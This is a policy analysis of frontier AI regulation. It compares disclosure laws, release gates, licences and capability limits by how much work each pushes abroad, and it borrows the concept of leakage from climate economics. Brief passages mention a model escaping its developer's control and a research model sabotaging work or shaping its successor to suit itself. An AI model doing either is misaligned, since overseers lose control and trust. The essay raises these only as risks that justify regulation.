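# Which Frontier AI Rules Cause Leakage: Disclosure Duties Compared with Limits on Capability

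## The rules, from publishing a report to stopping training

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the top of what anyone can currently build. "Frontier" is relative, so lawmakers who need a fixed threshold usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model works well. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each fragment of training text. By that rule, a model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion fragments of text, needs about 10^26 operations, or roughly three months of continuous work for 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. California, New York and the sponsors of a bill in Congress all chose 10^26 operations as their threshold.

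Very few companies work at this scale. The leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American. Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind, and no third country is close, though France has a serious developer in Mistral. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, and which no regulator can recall once they are released. Companies that are behind can catch up by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of a leader's progress without repeating the research.

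If the United States alone makes its developers slow down, American companies lose sales and part of their lead, and American users wait longer for better models. The dangerous work continues in China, where American inspectors can't see it, and might grow there if customers, researchers or investors move. Leakage is the increase in a regulated activity outside a country that the country's own rule causes. When leakage is severe, the country still bears all the losses from its rule but gains little safety.

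AI regulation ranges from requiring a developer to post a document on a website to requiring it to stop a training run. There is little reason to expect the developer or its foreign rivals to react to both in the same way.

### What a rule can take from a developer

The rules can be sorted by what the developer loses. Under a disclosure duty, the developer must reveal information about its models, safety practices or accidents, but stays free to build and release models. Under a release gate, it loses time because release has to wait for a test, a review or an approval, though training may continue. A licence is official permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases a model. A capability limit restricts how capable a system may be, how much compute may go into it, or how fast it may improve.

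These rules differ in whether and when a developer that has done everything the law requires of it can release a new model. Under a disclosure duty, it can do so immediately. Under a release gate, it must wait for the test to finish. Under a licensing rule, an official must approve the release and may refuse. A capability limit can make the model itself unlawful, whatever the developer has filed.

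The rules are not ordered by how much they cost developers. A licence that an official grants within a week might cost a developer less than a reporting duty that keeps forty lawyers busy. Real statutes also mix the four kinds of rule, and some provisions fall between two kinds.

### The laws already passed

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is almost purely a disclosure law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it came into force in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks in its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments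 and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. This duty is perhaps more valuable than the publishing requirements, because a company's strongest model is often one it has not released.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It counts harm as catastrophic only when a model contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

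Like California's law, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of California's standard period. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a payments-industry outlet. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE, unlike most of the others, has no protection for whistleblowers.

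Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). CSIS recounts that legislators had dropped similar requirements from two earlier bills. The first version of RAISE required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from the signed text after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it before the final version, which only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer, reports that a White House body called the SI Force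 has since also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

An audit is still a disclosure duty. The auditor checks what the company has published against internal records that the public never sees, which improves the information, but the developer doesn't need the auditor's approval to start its next training run. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which seems right.

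The European Union's AI Act is harder to place. Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate models below this threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply. The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for a serious disruption of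 critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health.

CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law, including mass manipulation and violations of rights. They don't, however, require outside evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Since August 2026, as The Next Web reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. The AI Act therefore combines disclosure duties with a power to restrict sales, though officials use that power only after a model exists and only within Europe. Because the Act is a market-based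 rule, it applies to anyone who sells in Europe, and a developer can't escape it by moving its offices.

### Why a threshold is not a cap

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. The 10^26 threshold in SB 53 works more like the income at which someone has to start filing a tax return, though critics sometimes read it as a cap on training compute. A developer that trains a model with 10^27 operations owes California the same documents as one that uses slightly more than 10^26, and it may use 10^28 the next year.

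A compute cap is an amount of training compute that a developer may not exceed. If the 10^26 threshold were a cap, a 10^27 run would be illegal. With a threshold, the developer compares the cost of the paperwork with the value of the bigger model, and for a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars it will normally accept the paperwork. At most, a threshold is likely to affect models close to the line, which a developer might shrink a little to stay under. Under a cap, the developer could train the bigger model only by breaking the law or training it in another country.

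How officials count the operations matters in both cases. For example, a developer might start with someone else's finished model and add a long second stage of training. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act counts the original training run together with any later substantial modification, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Whether such thresholds still cover the strongest models is a separate enforcement problem.

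### When a company has to keep its own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that breaks its own framework is liable for the same penalty, up to $1 million, as one that hides an accident. CSIS finds a duty to implement and publish a safety framework in all nine of the frameworks it compares. Publication alone looks like the mildest duty on the list, since most leading developers were writing such documents before any law required it.

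Suppose a company promises in its framework to hold back any model that gives expert help with biological weapons until certain safeguards work. If the law required only publication, a company that released the model anyway would face some bad press and perhaps a lawsuit for misleading its customers. Because the law requires compliance, the company's own promise becomes a condition on release that the state can enforce.

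That is more than disclosure, but how much more depends on what the company wrote. A developer can change its framework whenever it likes, provided that it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It also has a reason to write vaguely, since a prosecutor can hold it to any exact promise. A developer facing a costly delay under its own rules can therefore rewrite them, with some public embarrassment, and go ahead. This is close to ideal for limiting leakage, because hardly any company will write itself a rule that it would leave the country to escape. It is less good for safety, and how much less depends on how much companies mind being seen to weaken their commitments.

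### Three bills in Congress

None of the state laws lets an official block a model's release. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS notes that this "kill switch" was among the bill's most controversial provisions and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. CSIS also finds more broadly that the demanding state bills failed, while the modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

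By December 2026 that pattern had started to break at the federal level. Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it. According to Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift in what politicians will accept. They call two of the three the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills so far. Any of the three could still change a great deal or fail to pass.

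The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that ranged from worker training to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the draft's core provisions on frontier models as a separate bill seven weeks later, with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The July version covered any company in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a model above 10^26 operations or, in the words of Trahan's office, "initiated training" of one. The law would therefore apply to a developer while its model was still being trained. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise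 states its purpose as federal oversight of both development and deployment. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues judge the revised version the least prescriptive of the three.

Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19, and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists duties similar to those in SB 53: safety frameworks, incident reports, more transparency and civil penalties. The bill would also add what Maloy calls "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The bigger addition is what Jacobs calls a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that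 pose a serious and immediate danger. The bill is meant to set a minimum standard, so states could go further.

This emergency power only superficially resembles the kill switch in California's SB 1047, which concerned a developer's ability to shut down its own model. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the government withdraw a developer's permission, but only in an emergency. At other times, the developer would hand over information and release its model.

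Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act reverses that arrangement. Schiff introduced it on December 3, 2026, promising "commonsense regulations" in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues explain that the bill would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They add that this would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles such releases. OpenAI also openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS.

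An official can stop a model under either a power to block or a licence, but the two differ when the official does nothing, whether because of overwork, a lost file or a government shutdown. Under a power to block, the developer can release the model unless the regulator acts, whereas under a licence it must wait for approval, and its foreign rivals gain a day for each day of delay. This is why MONITOR sits further along the scale than the SAFE AI Act, even if the two regulators would stop exactly the same models.

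As these accounts describe them, none of the three bills sets a general limit on how capable a model may become. Even under MONITOR, a developer without a licence could keep training a model and presumably keep using it inside the company.

### Limits on capability itself

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill does set a ceiling on capability. Unveiled on September 23, 2026, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban is at the strict end of the scale. Many rules are possible between a licence and a permanent ban, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gives the best account of them.

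In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development. Pacing means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed without stopping it. In August, the letter prompted Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to propose, in *How to pace the US frontier*, four ways the United States could begin at home. They spent most of a week on the proposals and called them tentative, so the numbers below are best treated as examples. But they claimed that the government could already impose pacing with little time to set it up, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

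Lifland and colleagues' simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it is to check how AI companies use their compute, which they divide between training, research and inference (running finished models). A government could require a company to use all of its compute on inference for outside customers, leaving none to train new models. The company would keep its existing products and revenue. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap until the government has rules that let training resume.

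The next option lowers that 100% to a level a company could sustain for longer. The company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including the work that makes models more capable. This caps compute as a share instead of a number of operations, so if the company doubles its stock of chips, the compute available for that work can double too. Presumably for reasons like this, Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares when progress runs too fast or too slow. It could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, for instance, which combines many test results into one score.

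Auditors inside the companies would check the shares. Safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart, and a company could easily label one as the other, so the auditors wouldn't judge which was which. Any work would count toward the 25% if the company published all of its code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety allowance to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors. The proposal therefore uses disclosure, the mildest rule on the scale, to enforce one close to the harshest. The drawback for leakage is that competitors in China can read the publications too.

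Another option restricts what companies may do with their best models, without limiting compute. Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research, so a better model helps to build the next one. The proposal would cap the capability of models used for this work, most simply by age. A company could use a model for AI research only if that model had finished training at least nine months earlier. It could train and sell newer models in the meantime. The cap rises automatically as models age, so progress continues, but this feedback loop slows. The delay also postpones the point at which a company hands its research to a model that could sabotage it or shape its successor to suit itself. The group thinks the government should choose either this or the compute shares, not both.

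The option Lifland and colleagues like best in principle is also the hardest to carry out. Instead of limiting compute or the age of models, the government would limit risk, and independent assessors would estimate how much of it each company was creating. Their example is a ceiling of 1% existential risk per month, which is less strict than it sounds, because a year at that ceiling adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe from one company. They like the incentives this would create. A company with a strong argument that its next model is safe could build it, and all of the companies would have a reason to agree on safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient. But such a risk can't be counted the way chips can, so assessors would have to rely on judgement. Lifland and colleagues concede that this leaves the scheme more exposed to an incompetent or malicious government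 than the cruder options are.

Only the first of the four is a pause; the others slow development without stopping it. All four apply to models inside the company, including ones it may never release, whereas the other rules on the scale affect the developer mainly at or near release. The four are also meant as a first step. The group recommends that the United States turn domestic pacing into international pacing if it can, and the earlier the better.

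## What counts as leakage

Economists worked out the idea of leakage for climate policy. If one country taxes carbon emissions and its neighbour doesn't, a steel mill may shut in the first country while another expands in the second, and the atmosphere is hardly better off. In the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the UN's panel of climate scientists defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. The same formula works for AI:

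leakage rate = increase in the regulated activity abroad ÷ reduction at home

The rule has to cause both quantities in the fraction. The numerator is the amount of leakage and the whole fraction is the rate, but people often call both "leakage". The UN Environment Programme's glossary entry *Emission Leakage* lists three meanings: a shift of emissions from strict countries to lax ones, the increase abroad that a policy causes, and the rate.

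Suppose a compute cap in the United States reduces domestic training by 40 units, where a unit is a fixed number of operations. American developers move 10 of those units to data centres abroad, and foreign rivals train 6 more units than they would have without the cap. Leakage is 16 units, or 40% of the domestic reduction (16 ÷ 40), and training worldwide falls by 24 units.

Now suppose the country adopts a reporting duty instead. The duty removes 1 unit, because one developer decides that a marginal model isn't worth the paperwork, and 0.2 units of that move abroad. The leakage rate is 20%, half the cap's rate, but the amount leaked is only an eightieth of the cap's 16 units and too small to worry about.

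The rate becomes even odder when the reduction at home is tiny. If the reporting duty removed 1 unit and 2 appeared abroad, the rate would be 200%, and the world would have slightly more training than before. If every developer files its reports and trains what it had planned, the reduction is zero and the rate is undefined. A reporting duty isn't meant to reduce training, but regulators can lose sight of training that moves abroad, so it's better to compare the 0.2 units with all the training the duty covers.

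AI leakage also lacks a natural unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but the harm from a given amount of training depends on what is trained and who trains it. The same number of operations abroad could produce a hundred small models or one very dangerous one, and the developer that takes over the work might be more careful than the one that gave it up, or much less careful. A leakage rate measured in training operations is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the risk has moved.

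### Compared with what?

Because frontier training is growing fast nearly everywhere, "increase" and "reduction" have to be measured against what would have happened without the policy, not against last year. *Leakage effect*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity panel, reproduces a 2014 IPCC definition that measures the reduction this way, "relative to a baseline".

Suppose American developers did 100 units of training last year and would have done 200 this year, but the cap holds them to 160 at home. The cap has reduced training at home by 40 units, even though it rose by 60. Foreign rivals did 50 units last year and 86 this year. If they would have reached 80 without the cap, only 6 of their 36 extra units are leakage. Nobody can observe the 200 or the 80, so anyone measuring leakage has to estimate both. Forecasts of next year's AI training can be badly wrong, and the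 error could easily be bigger than the 6.

Climate economists give the same warning. According to slides from TGO, Thailand's greenhouse gas agency, production can fall in a regulated country and rise in an unregulated one because of wages, innovation or closeness to growing markets, so the pattern alone "does not prove carbon leakage".

Whether a move counts as leakage also depends on which jurisdiction's border is used. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tax on data centres gives companies a reason to move computation to "another state or another country" with lower taxes. A training run that moves from California to Texas is leakage for California but not for the United States.

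### How the work gets abroad

Climate economists usually distinguish between the ways emissions leak. Peszko (2022) lists a short-term channel, in which companies that pay for carbon lose market share to those that don't, and a long-term one, in which new investment goes to places without a carbon price. The German environment agency's report (Umweltbundesamt 2018) separates production from investment in much the same way. Both also include leakage through the fuel market. When one group of countries burns less oil, the price falls and everyone else can afford to burn more.

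In AI, leakage can happen when a developer moves its staff, chips and models to another country. It can also happen when the developer stays where it is but trains or invests abroad, for example by renting computing power in a foreign data centre or building its next one in the Gulf instead of Texas. This is less visible than relocating, and it can happen one training run at a time. People worried about rules pushing activity abroad before the current AI laws existed. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies avoid AI rules, quotes Konstantinos Komaitis's warning that burdensome British rules would lead online platforms to move their servers abroad.

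In the remaining channel, foreign rivals expand where the regulated developer pulls back, even if that developer does nothing abroad. Customers who can't get a better American model may pay for a Chinese one, and the revenue can fund more training. Rivals might also buy inputs that the rule frees up, as happens with oil. If American companies buy fewer chips, others can buy them, perhaps more cheaply. US export controls limit how far this can help China, though they do less to stop a company in France or Japan. A pause that lets companies keep running finished models for customers, like the one the AI Futures Project proposed, keeps the chips in use at home and frees few of them for anyone else.

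Peszko adds that most companies compete on productivity as well as cost, while sellers of commodities compete heavily on cost. A frontier model is very unlike a commodity because customers pay for what it can do. A leading developer should therefore lose very few customers over a few million dollars in reporting costs. It should lose more under a capability limit, which restricts what customers are paying for.

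### When a rule at home slows work abroad

Leakage can also be negative, meaning that a rule at home reduces the activity abroad as well. In *Negative Leakage*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014) show how a carbon tax can do this, using a mathematical model of two sectors that share a pool of resources, such as workers and capital. A tax on carbon in one sector raises the price of its product, so consumers buy more from the other sector and its emissions rise, which is ordinary leakage. But the taxed sector also replaces carbon with clean inputs, which draws resources out of the other sector, so that sector may shrink and emit less. They call this the abatement resource effect. It can't produce negative leakage if the two products are perfect substitutes, because consumers then switch to the untaxed one.

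In an AI version of this effect, a developer facing a capability limit would spend its money on safety research and hire people who would otherwise have built models for a foreign rival. That could happen between San Francisco and London. The effect seems weaker between the United States and China, where export controls already divide the chip market and few researchers move freely between the leading companies.

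Copying is a more likely cause, because rivals that learn from American models have less to learn when those models improve more slowly. The newsletter *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign release is "downstream" of what American models can publicly do.

In the example of the cap, suppose that no American training moves abroad and foreign rivals train 6 units less instead of 6 units more. The leakage rate is then −6 ÷ 40 = −15%, and the world has 46 fewer units of training instead of 24. The sign can also depend on the unit of measurement. A Chinese company with nothing new to copy might spend more compute on its own research and still end up with a weaker model. Leakage would then be positive if measured in operations but negative if measured in capability.

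### A rival already at full speed

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, who are already using every chip they can get and hiring everyone they can. The United States then pauses its frontier training for six months. Chinese developers spend those months doing exactly what they would have done anyway, and make six months of progress.

The pause has prevented training in the United States and caused no extra training in China, so leakage is zero. But the American lead has shrunk from eight months to two.

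That loss of relative position does real harm, but it is worth distinguishing from leakage, even though many people would use the word for both. Leakage cancels part of the reduction a country expected from its policy. A shrinking lead leaves that reduction intact but changes who will build the most capable model and under whose laws. The two also need different fixes. If American companies are renting data centres abroad, Congress can extend the rule to those data centres, but that will not slow a Chinese company that was already working at full speed.

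Leakage and falling behind can also happen separately. An American developer that moves a training run to Norway to get around a cap has caused leakage but hasn't fallen behind. If the six-month pause lasted ten months instead, China would be two months ahead even with no leakage. So finding no leakage isn't enough to show that a country can safely pause alone.

Whether this case counts as leakage depends on the baseline. The slides from TGO recommend comparing the outcome with "symmetric regulation", where both countries have the same rule. If China had paused too, its developers would have trained nothing for six months, so by that comparison all the training they did could look like leakage. This comparison is useful for measuring what a country loses by acting alone, but it includes training that the American rule didn't cause.

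No real rival is likely to be at full speed in quite this sense. A Chinese developer that is short of chips can't use new customers' money to buy the best American ones, but it can buy worse ones. It might also push harder once it sees a chance to overtake, or ease off because the pressure has gone. True leakage in this case is probably small rather than zero, and it could be positive or negative.

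### Costs, cheating and missing products

Compliance costs may cause leakage, but they are not themselves leakage. If a company spends $10 million on reports and then trains the same model in the same building, no leakage has occurred.

Evasion at home is also separate from leakage. A developer might split a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees a run above the legal threshold. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare this with money launderers who break a large deposit into small ones. They think it would be hard at the frontier. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so with a threshold just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers, each with enormous spare capacity. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* is more critical of size thresholds, calling them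 brittle and open to restructuring around the cutoff.

Evasion makes the official leakage rate too low, because the true reduction at home is smaller than the reported one. If a cap is supposed to remove 40 units at home and activity abroad rises by 16 units, the official rate is 40%. But if developers secretly carry on with 8 of those 40 units, the true reduction is only 32 and the true rate is 50%.

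*AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, uses "evasion" differently, to mean moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to sell to customers in the original country. This is leakage when the activity abroad grows as a result. The paper distinguishes evasion from withdrawal, in which a company gives up the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

Withdrawing a product from a market isn't leakage, though it can look that way to customers who wanted the product. In their summary for the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Meta and Apple have held back some of their newest models from Europe, blaming unclear law. Europeans went without the models or waited for them. But a company that trains a model in America and doesn't sell it in Europe hasn't moved any training out of Europe. If the rule was meant to keep a risky product away from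 Europeans, withdrawal achieves that, though Europeans also lose the product's benefits.

### A moved headquarters and a foreign data centre

If an American developer moves its headquarters to Toronto but keeps its engineers in San Francisco, still trains its models in Texas and serves its American customers as before, there is no leakage, because no training has moved. If a badly written cap applied only to companies with American headquarters, the move would let the developer train the forbidden model in Texas. The cap would then have failed within the United States because of a drafting error, which is much easier to fix than leakage.

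Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a developer which still relies on American cloud providers remains within the US government's reach. To escape it, the developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and models, and the president could block much of that with export controls and emergency powers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that a company can move to Europe and keep using American data centres. It can, but for a rule about training, this is the same as the Toronto case. Another commenter makes a stronger point, that foreign companies such as Mistral already hire staff away from American developers without any objection from Washington. Staff who leave one at a time because of a rule can contribute to real leakage even if no company moves its headquarters.

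A developer might stay in San Francisco while its American staff run a training job in a data centre in Norway. If it chose Norway for the cheap electricity and would have done so without a US cap on training, this isn't leakage. If it chose Norway because of the cap, this is leakage even though no employee has moved, since the regulated activity is training, which happens where the chips are.

Google did something similar with books. According to Lancieri and colleagues, it scanned them in the United States, where copyright law has a broad "fair use" defence, then offered Google Books in Europe, where it avoided liability because the copying had happened elsewhere. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) see the same opening for AI in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI regulation. A developer can train on copyrighted work in a country that allows it and export the finished model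 to Britain. The EU restricts the use of models trained abroad without following EU copyright law, but Britain doesn't. In 2025 the House of Lords voted repeatedly to close this gap, and the House of Commons rejected the change.

A government can often close such a gap by writing the rule to follow the company or the product. The US CLOUD Act makes American companies hand over data under a warrant wherever the server is. Congress passed it after a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to produce emails stored in Europe. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers when they intend their systems' output to be used in the EU, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes the Act as saying this is to prevent circumvention. The Norwegian training run is therefore probably the easiest kind of leakage to fix by rewriting the rule, although the government would still have to find out about the run.

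### Regulatory flight

Writers on AI policy tend to call leakage "regulatory flight", though they don't all mean the same thing by it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) raise it briefly among the open questions in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from AI companies, universities and think tanks. They write that rules for frontier AI "could prove counterproductive" if they give companies a reason to move their activities somewhere less strict. They suggest a market-based rule, which would apply to the models that people in a country can use, since few people will move abroad to use a better model and developers want to keep their customers.

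This works well for a developer that moves abroad but still wants to sell at home. It doesn't cover a foreign rival that sells elsewhere, or a powerful model that a company uses only internally in another country. Anderljung and colleagues also hope that developers will voluntarily follow strict rules outside the places that made them, as scholars say has happened with Californian and European rules. Lancieri and colleagues doubt this will happen with AI, because other governments have too much at stake to let foreigners set their rules. If they are right, a country can still control what developers sell inside it, but shouldn't count on its rules spreading.

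Ritchie and colleagues mostly worry about withdrawal. Britain is a small market, so a company that dislikes a new British requirement may stop selling there. They recommend building on what many companies already do, which they think would let Britain set high standards without driving innovation offshore.

Heim and colleagues come closest to describing leakage as climate economists understand it. They want cloud companies to keep records of large training runs, check who is behind them and sometimes cut customers off. They warn that if only one country required this, developers and cloud companies might relocate or move their workloads. Moving workloads would take little effort, because the large cloud companies already have data centres in many countries and customers can use them remotely. Heim and colleagues also expect the riskiest projects to be among those that leave. If so, a leakage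 rate of 10% measured by operations could be much higher when measured by risk. They call for research on the elasticity of the market, meaning how strongly companies respond to a difference in rules, but they don't estimate it.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) adapts the climate term, coining "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid buying permits for the compute they use to run their models. It also adopts the usual climate remedy, which is to give out the permits for free. But the paper only speculates that companies would move, and its definition leaves out cases where rivals expand without any company relocating.

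Lancieri and colleagues are more sceptical about flight, which they call relatively rare even among companies that sell digital products. Moving is expensive for a business that depends on large physical assets, and cheap for one that sells something it can copy and send over the internet. A frontier developer has huge, fixed data centres, but its product is a file, so it is more likely to rent someone else's data centre than to relocate. Companies also know that a government can extend its law to cover them after they move, which removes much of the benefit of moving.

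Lancieri and colleagues also consider how the other country's government responds. A government that attracts regulated companies gets jobs and tax revenue while the harm falls partly on its neighbours, so it has a reason to loosen its rules further. They argue that Ireland did this with technology companies inside the EU, and that Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives. An estimate of leakage that assumes foreign law stays fixed could therefore be too low. Companies could also move into the United States as well as out of it. Lancieri and colleagues read the Trump administration's deregulatory order of January 2025 as a possible invitation for companies to move operations there.

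Companies can also influence regulation by threatening to leave, even if none of them does. Redwood Research notes that AI companies have tried to use relocation as a bargaining chip against regulation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing investment from highly mobile foreign companies may be one reason Britain's Labour government has been slow to pass the frontier AI law it promised. If a government drops a rule for this reason, the leakage rate doesn't capture the effect, because the rule reduces nothing at home.

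## Compliance cost: paperwork, delay and forgone capability

A threat to leave is credible only if staying would cost the company more than going. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips in Texas won't abandon them to save a few million in legal fees, but it might train its next model elsewhere if the law at home forbids that model. So it matters how much a rule costs, and also how the cost grows with the company. It has three parts:

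cost of a rule = fixed cost + (time lost × value of that time) + value of capability never built

The fixed cost of paperwork covers staff, lawyers and auditors, and depends little on the size of the model or the company. A safety report on a $1 billion model isn't ten times as long as one on a $100 million model. Delay costs a company more the more it sells. A cap on capability costs a developer what the forbidden model would have earned, minus what it would have cost to train. Delay ends when the model comes out, but a cap keeps costing the developer money for as long as it rules out models the developer could otherwise sell.

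A disclosure duty imposes almost only the fixed cost. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lets a developer publish its report on a new model when it releases the model, so a company that has the report ready loses no time. Illinois requires an audit once a year, regardless of what the company releases. A release gate adds delay, and a licence adds both delay and some chance of refusal. A compute cap may require little paperwork and cause no delay, yet still cost more than any of these, because it stops the developer from building the best model it could. A pause starts as a delay and turns into lost capability if it lasts. The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would cost a developer nothing in most years, but perhaps a great deal in a year when it was used.

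Even a disclosure law can delay a release if the company has promised in its safety framework to test first. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, who sponsored the act in the New York legislature, describes a company that tests for six months and loses customers to a rival that tests for three. He argues that a legal minimum stops companies from gaining by cutting corners. That works among the companies the law covers, but a foreign rival that sells elsewhere can still test for three months.

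### Estimates of the paperwork

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a quarterly survey of frontier developers. A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or a very large computing cluster, would have had to notify BIS and then answer questions about its security, model weights and safety tests within 30 days. BIS estimated that the survey would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies would qualify (Federal Register, 2024). With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each. BIS did not explain the 5,000 hours or convert them to dollars, but at $150 an hour, roughly the rate for an employee who costs $300,000 a year, 333 hours would cost about $50,000.

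The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told BIS that its estimate was far too low, according to Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, also cites the head of a firm that helps shops take cryptocurrency payments, who estimated $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. That looks too high. At $150 an hour, it implies 3,800 to 5,400 hours per company, which is most or all of the time BIS expected from the entire industry.

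Rinehart's criticism of official estimates in general is better supported. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them and found that 76 didn't convert hours into dollars. It also found large errors in both directions. Rinehart instead asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers. For the first year of the BIS survey, Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. Rinehart concludes that official figures are probably too optimistic, but for this rule only Claude's estimate was far above BIS's 333 hours, and ChatGPT's was below it. Even 1,140 hours would cost only about $171,000.

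Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used the same method on RAISE. The chatbots' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000. The estimates were based on an earlier version of the bill that still required outside audits, so they are probably too high for the law New York enacted. They are also guesses, and none of them come from a developer's accounts.

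California's analysts estimated only what SB 53 would cost the state. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis, estimated that the state Department of Justice would need about $2 million a year, including eight staff. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) repeated those figures for the final bill. There seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer.

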